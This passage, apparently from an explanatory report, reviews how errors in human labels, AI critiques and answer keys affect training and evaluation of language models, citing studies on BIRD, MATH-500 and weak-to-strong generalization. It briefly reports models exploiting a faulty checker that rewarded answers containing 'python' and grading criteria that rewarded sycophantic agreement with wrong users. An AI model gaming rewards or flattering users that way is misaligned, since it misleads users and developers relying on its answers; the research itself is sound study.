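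Newer models find many faults, but not all. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93 because they missed different errors, which is a reason to use critics from more than one company. The remaining seven were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The specialists in the teaching study likewise caught fewer of the AI's errors when it had missed something (40%) than when it had reported something that wasn't there (51%).

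Litvak did not count false alarms. A critic that lists 30 faults, 25 of them imaginary, uses up the annotator's time and may persuade them to reject a good answer.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on AI help. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on eight safety-related datasets. With the kinds of help they tested, people corrected the AI's mistakes less often, even when their overall accuracy rose.

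Showing annotators an AI's verdicts can make their labels more accurate overall while making them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI judges 90 of 100 responses correctly. Working alone, an annotator gets 70 of those 90 right and 6 of the other 10, for a total of 76. After seeing the AI's verdicts, the same annotator gets 86 of the 90 right but only 3 of the 10, for a total of 89. The annotator now catches half as many of the AI's mistakes, and the developer would have got slightly more accurate labels from the AI alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which studied how to combine people and AI in checking facts, also notes that people find it harder to add value once the AI is better than they are.

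A critique that only lists faults may do less harm than a verdict, because the annotator still has to decide. But it resembles the suggestions that annotators are tempted to copy, so the same precautions apply.

Replacing the annotators with an AI judge doesn't guarantee honest corrections either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and empathy. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small model with 20 such sets of criteria, and with 20 that favoured the opposite value. The rate of unwarranted agreement was 39.9% with the original criteria and 36.9% with the opposite ones. The researchers deliberately picked values likely to cause trouble, so the result shows that the problem can arise but doesn't establish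 how common it is.

### Separate ratings for truth and liking

When annotators give one overall score, the developer can't tell how much of it reflects accuracy. Hosking and colleagues compared overall scores from one group of workers with lists of specific errors from another. A refusal to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Rating accuracy separately would let the developer decide how much weight to give it.

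Asking about errors also changes what people notice. Workers who first went through a list of possible faults gave overall scores that reflected those faults more closely than the scores of workers who had not seen the list.

But people find it hard to keep the two judgements apart. When the researchers showed workers a response to the wrong prompt, the workers rated it as less factual, though its claims were just as true. And the workers who overlooked most of the errors in authoritative responses were already answering a separate question about factual accuracy, so adding such a question cannot make up for missing knowledge. It is more useful to have specialists judge whether a response is true and a broad group of users judge whether they like it. The developer can then correct the ratings of truth without overruling real differences of taste.

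Separate truth ratings could also help correct sycophancy during training. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. In the chicken example, a penalty of 0.41 points would cancel the annotators' preference and keep the share of agreeing responses unchanged. The developer needs to know which users are wrong, because penalizing all agreement would also discourage the chatbot from agreeing with users who are right.

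## Wrong answer keys: a database-query dataset corrected by hand

In RLVR, a program checks a model's answers against a key, so flattery and confident wording don't help, but mistakes in the key can still mislead the model.

Researchers have studied such mistakes closely in text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question in ordinary English into SQL, a language for querying databases. BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL dataset, pairs questions with queries written by human annotators. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) describes a BIRD question that asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. The annotators took this to mean K-12, so their query ranks schools by a count that includes kindergarten pupils.

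### How a wrong key punishes a right answer

The training program grades a model's query by running it on the database and comparing the result with the result of the annotators' query. A model that correctly leaves out kindergarten may therefore name a different school than the annotators' query does and receive no reward.

Most open reasoning models learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts each question several times. Each attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0, and the algorithm compares it with the rest of the group:

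$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and attempts with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose that out of 16 attempts, four are correct, two repeat the annotators' mistake and ten are wrong in other ways. With a correct answer key, the four correct attempts each get an $A_i$ of 1.7 and the others get −0.6. With the annotators' key, the two that repeat the mistake each get 2.6 and all the others get −0.4, including the four correct ones.

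If none of the model's 16 attempts matches the wrong key, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls such a label inactive, because it only wastes data. A wrong label is active if the model can match it, and training then reinforces the mistake.

### Correcting 600 items

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured how much harm BIRD's errors do. They took 600 random items from its training set. One researcher proposed corrections and a second checked them independently, and they repeated this until each correction passed. A third researcher settled the only two disagreements. They corrected 372 of the 600 items, or 62%.

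They then trained five open models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GPT-OSS and Llama families, with between 32 billion and 685 billion parameters, on the original items and again on the corrected ones. Each model went through the data ten times and made 16 attempts at every question. Models trained on the original items scored between 5.7% and 12.1% lower than those trained on the corrected ones. The corrected training file seems to have held 588 items instead of 600, but that difference is probably too small to explain the gap.

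To get trustworthy answers for the test, Zhu and Kang used 498 BIRD questions that the company Arcwise had checked separately, correcting 161. Two of the researchers inspected the corrections and agreed with them. However, Jin and Zhu's team, which included Kang, found errors in 52.8% of the same questions, so about 100 may still have been faulty. This probably made the measured gap smaller, because a model that has learned the annotators' habits will sometimes match their remaining mistakes.

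BIRD had already gone through independent annotators and then an expert review, so these errors got past more than one person. Some errors are slips that a closer look could catch. In Spider 2.0-Snow, a similar dataset, a question asks about the weather at a point in the Persian Gulf, but the annotators swapped the coordinates and wrote a query for a point in Ukraine. The K-12 mistake came from missing knowledge, and other items are faulty because the question can reasonably be read in several ways. Better pay might reduce the slips, but ambiguous questions need rewriting.

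### The dispute over incorrect mathematics answers

Earlier experiments had suggested that wrong answer keys hardly matter. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, with several kinds of reward. For one of them, they kept only the problems where the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded the model for giving that answer. The table shows how much each reward improved the model's score on MATH-500, a standard test, from a starting point of 49.4%.

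| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer chosen as the key | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The wrong answers generally failed to help models from the Llama and OLMo families, and made some worse. Shao and colleagues suggest that training Qwen mostly brought out abilities it already had. Before training, Qwen wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training with any of the flawed rewards, it used code about 90% of the time or more. Making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue similarly that reinforcement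 learning should at least beat better prompting.

The model's training data may also have included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and correctly reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases. A Llama model did so in 3.8%. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after the models' training data ended, Shao and colleagues found that rewards based on something other than the correct answer changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

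Zhu and Kang raised a different problem. Many of the answers marked incorrect were correct. They first looked at 20 of these at random and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the key, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise the right answer in an unfamiliar format.

To remove correct labels from the data, they had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, then used a checking program and GPT-5 to find labels that matched one. They removed these matches, which made up 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems. They found no correct labels in a final sample of 100, which suggests that less than about 3% of the remaining labels are correct.

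After training on these wrong answers alone, the model scored 9.0% lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct ones. On two sets of competition problems, it scored 10.0% and 8.5% lower. It did no better than a model rewarded for any answer in the required format. When only 10% of the answers were wrong, it scored 1.5% lower on average.

The two teams agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Both found that training on wrong answers improved this model's score on the first try. But when Zhu and Kang gave it several attempts at each problem, it solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than before training. The wrong answers were the model's own usual mistakes, so they were easy to match. It earned 149% more reward from them than from correct answers, so the reward did little to encourage a search for a better method.

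Random answers did the most damage. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as the key, the model scored between 6.7% and 27.8% lower than before training. This is surprising, because a model should rarely match a random number, and a label it never matches is inactive. One possible reason is that GRPO gives great weight to rare successes. A single lucky match among 16 attempts gets a weight of 3.9, more than twice what each correct attempt got in the earlier example.

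Zhu and Kang also tried five algorithms meant to stabilize training or make it less sensitive to errors. With half of the answers wrong, none improved on ordinary GRPO by more than 2% on every test, and all scored 3.1% to 7.3% below ordinary training on correct answers. One of the algorithms corrects the rewards using the error rate, much like the loss correction for preference labels. It did no better, even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true rate, because it assumes that errors are independent of the question. On BIRD it scored 5.1% to 16.3% below training on the corrected items.

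### Why other studies find more tolerance

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the checker's verdict on a random share of mathematics questions, so that every wrong answer to those questions earned a reward and every right one earned nothing. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) did the same with short programming problems, but drew new reversals each time the model returned to a problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an experiment closer to Zhu and Kang's, in which the researchers replaced correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong one.

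| Study | What was wrong | Result compared with correct data |
|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | verdicts on 40% of mathematics questions | 72.0% correct instead of 75.9% |
| Plesner and colleagues | verdicts on 20% of programming problems | within 1 point |
| *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* | up to 30% of the answer key | close in most settings |
| Zhu and Kang | 10% of the mathematics answer key | 1.5% lower |
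| Zhu and Kang | 62% of the BIRD items | 5.7–12.1% lower |

Randomly reversed verdicts partly cancel out, as randomly flipped preference labels do. If 20% are reversed, a model trained on a problem ten times receives the right verdict about eight times. But a wrong answer key in BIRD gave the wrong verdict on all ten passes through the data.

Plesner and colleagues say their experiments don't cover this kind of persistent error. Their result is also less precise than it looks, since the margin of error at 20% allows a loss of nearly three points. Lv and colleagues found that training collapsed when they reversed half of the verdicts, and that a Llama model tolerated errors much less well than Qwen did.

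The third experiment is harder to reconcile with Zhu and Kang's, because its wrong answers were also fixed and came from the model. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even with 70% of the answer key wrong, although Llama deteriorated at 50%. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as tolerating errors. A loss of 1.5% at a 10% error rate is "close" to the result with correct data, and a model can keep most of its gains while falling clearly short of what it would have gained from correct answers. If some of the replacement answers were correct, as in Shao and colleagues' data, the models would also be less tolerant than the experiment suggests.

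Gupta and Joshi conclude that the outcome depends less on the number of errors than on whether the model can learn to exploit them. In one experiment they describe, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) likewise reports that the overall error rate poorly predicts whether systematic errors will slow learning, stop it early or ruin the model. Wrong answer keys like those Zhu and Kang studied usually do less damage, because a model can't use a single trick to earn rewards on every question. Gupta and Joshi also note that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, so some of the reported tolerance of errors may be peculiar to Qwen.

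Correcting the answer key during training may work better than changing the algorithm. The researchers who distinguished active from inactive labels replaced a suspect answer with the model's most common answer, but only if the model's answer was becoming more frequent and had stayed the same over time. This raised scores by an average of 3.6% to 3.9% on problems like those in training. The method relies on the model's most common answer being right, so it would probably fail where the model makes the same mistake as the annotators.

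### When the test has wrong answers

Researchers knew about errors in test sets long before RLVR. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong, and warned that this could change which model looked best. The error rates in text-to-SQL are far higher. Jin and Zhu found errors in 62.8% of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow questions with public answers and in more than half of the BIRD test questions.

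To see how much this mattered, they corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and retested all 16 open-source systems from its public leaderboard. Relative changes in score ranged from −7% to +31%, and some systems moved up or down by nine places. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first.

The original ranking on these 100 questions was similar to the ranking on all 1,534, with a correlation of 0.85, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Its correlation with the corrected ranking was only 0.32, too weak to distinguish from chance with 16 systems. Each system's exact rank is uncertain because a single question changes its score by a percentage point. But the systems answered the same questions both times, so different questions can't explain the changes in rank. A company that picked a system from the original leaderboard could easily have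 chosen the wrong one.

Jin and Zhu found many of the errors with an AI reviewer that runs its own queries on the database and writes a report. Experts made the final decisions and upheld 83% of the reviewer's objections on BIRD. The reviewer also caught 85.7% of the errors that Arcwise's experts had found earlier. A developer could use such a reviewer to choose which answers to pay an expert to check, as with the disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam.

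### When a model can outperform its labels

A model sometimes becomes more accurate than the labels it learned from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced a way to study this, with a small model standing in for fallible human annotators. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the steps. Researchers first train the small model on correct labels, then have it label data for a larger model. They also train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done. The result is the share of the gap that the larger model closes:

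$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

If the small supervisor scores 60%, the larger student 72% and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered 60% of the gap.

This can work because the larger model already learned much of the task in its earlier training. The labels show it which task to do, and it can disregard the ones that don't fit. But it may also learn to imitate its supervisor's mistakes. The 2023 study reduced this problem on most datasets by adding a training term that strengthens the larger model's confidence in its own predictions. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds two conditions from theory. The supervisor must be reasonably accurate, and the larger model mustn't train on its labels for too long.

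The method also works less well when the student is far more capable than its supervisor. In image recognition, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the student recovered a steadily smaller share of the gap as the supervisor got weaker. Mistakes like the K-12 one may also cause difficulty, because they follow a simple rule that a capable student can learn.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used no human labels at all. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for a set of labels $D$ with a high score on

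$$U(D)=\alpha\,P(D)-I(D)$$

Here $P(D)$ measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, $I(D)$ counts contradictions between labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Without $I(D)$, the method could score well by giving every item the same label. The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks an item, gives it the label the model finds most likely, fixes any contradictions, and usually keeps the change only if the score improves.

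Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on correct labels at judging mathematical solutions and at recognising common misconceptions. The result on misconceptions is encouraging for questions like the one about refreezing chicken, since a model may know the facts even when most annotators don't. The method also beat crowd workers' labels at judging which of two chatbot responses was more helpful and harmless, but only one worker had labelled each pair, so better human labels might have done as well.

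In a larger test, Wen and colleagues used the method to label 5,000 preference pairs, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this chatbot scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's regular human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety but lower scores on mathematics and coding. The scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so the test doesn't show which chatbot people would have preferred.

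The method can only bring out an idea the model already has. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems, where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to discover this private preference, and the method did no better than guessing. A developer with particular wishes, such as how cautious a chatbot should be about food safety, would still have to express them through labels or written instructions.

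Training a model on its own answers can also go wrong over time. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that a model trained on its own majority answers improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly, because each round of training reinforced its mistakes and made the next round's labels less accurate. Training remained stable when the researchers left out the wrong labels, which required knowing which ones were wrong. But a developer may not need to check every label. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which buying correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented such a collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose at random.
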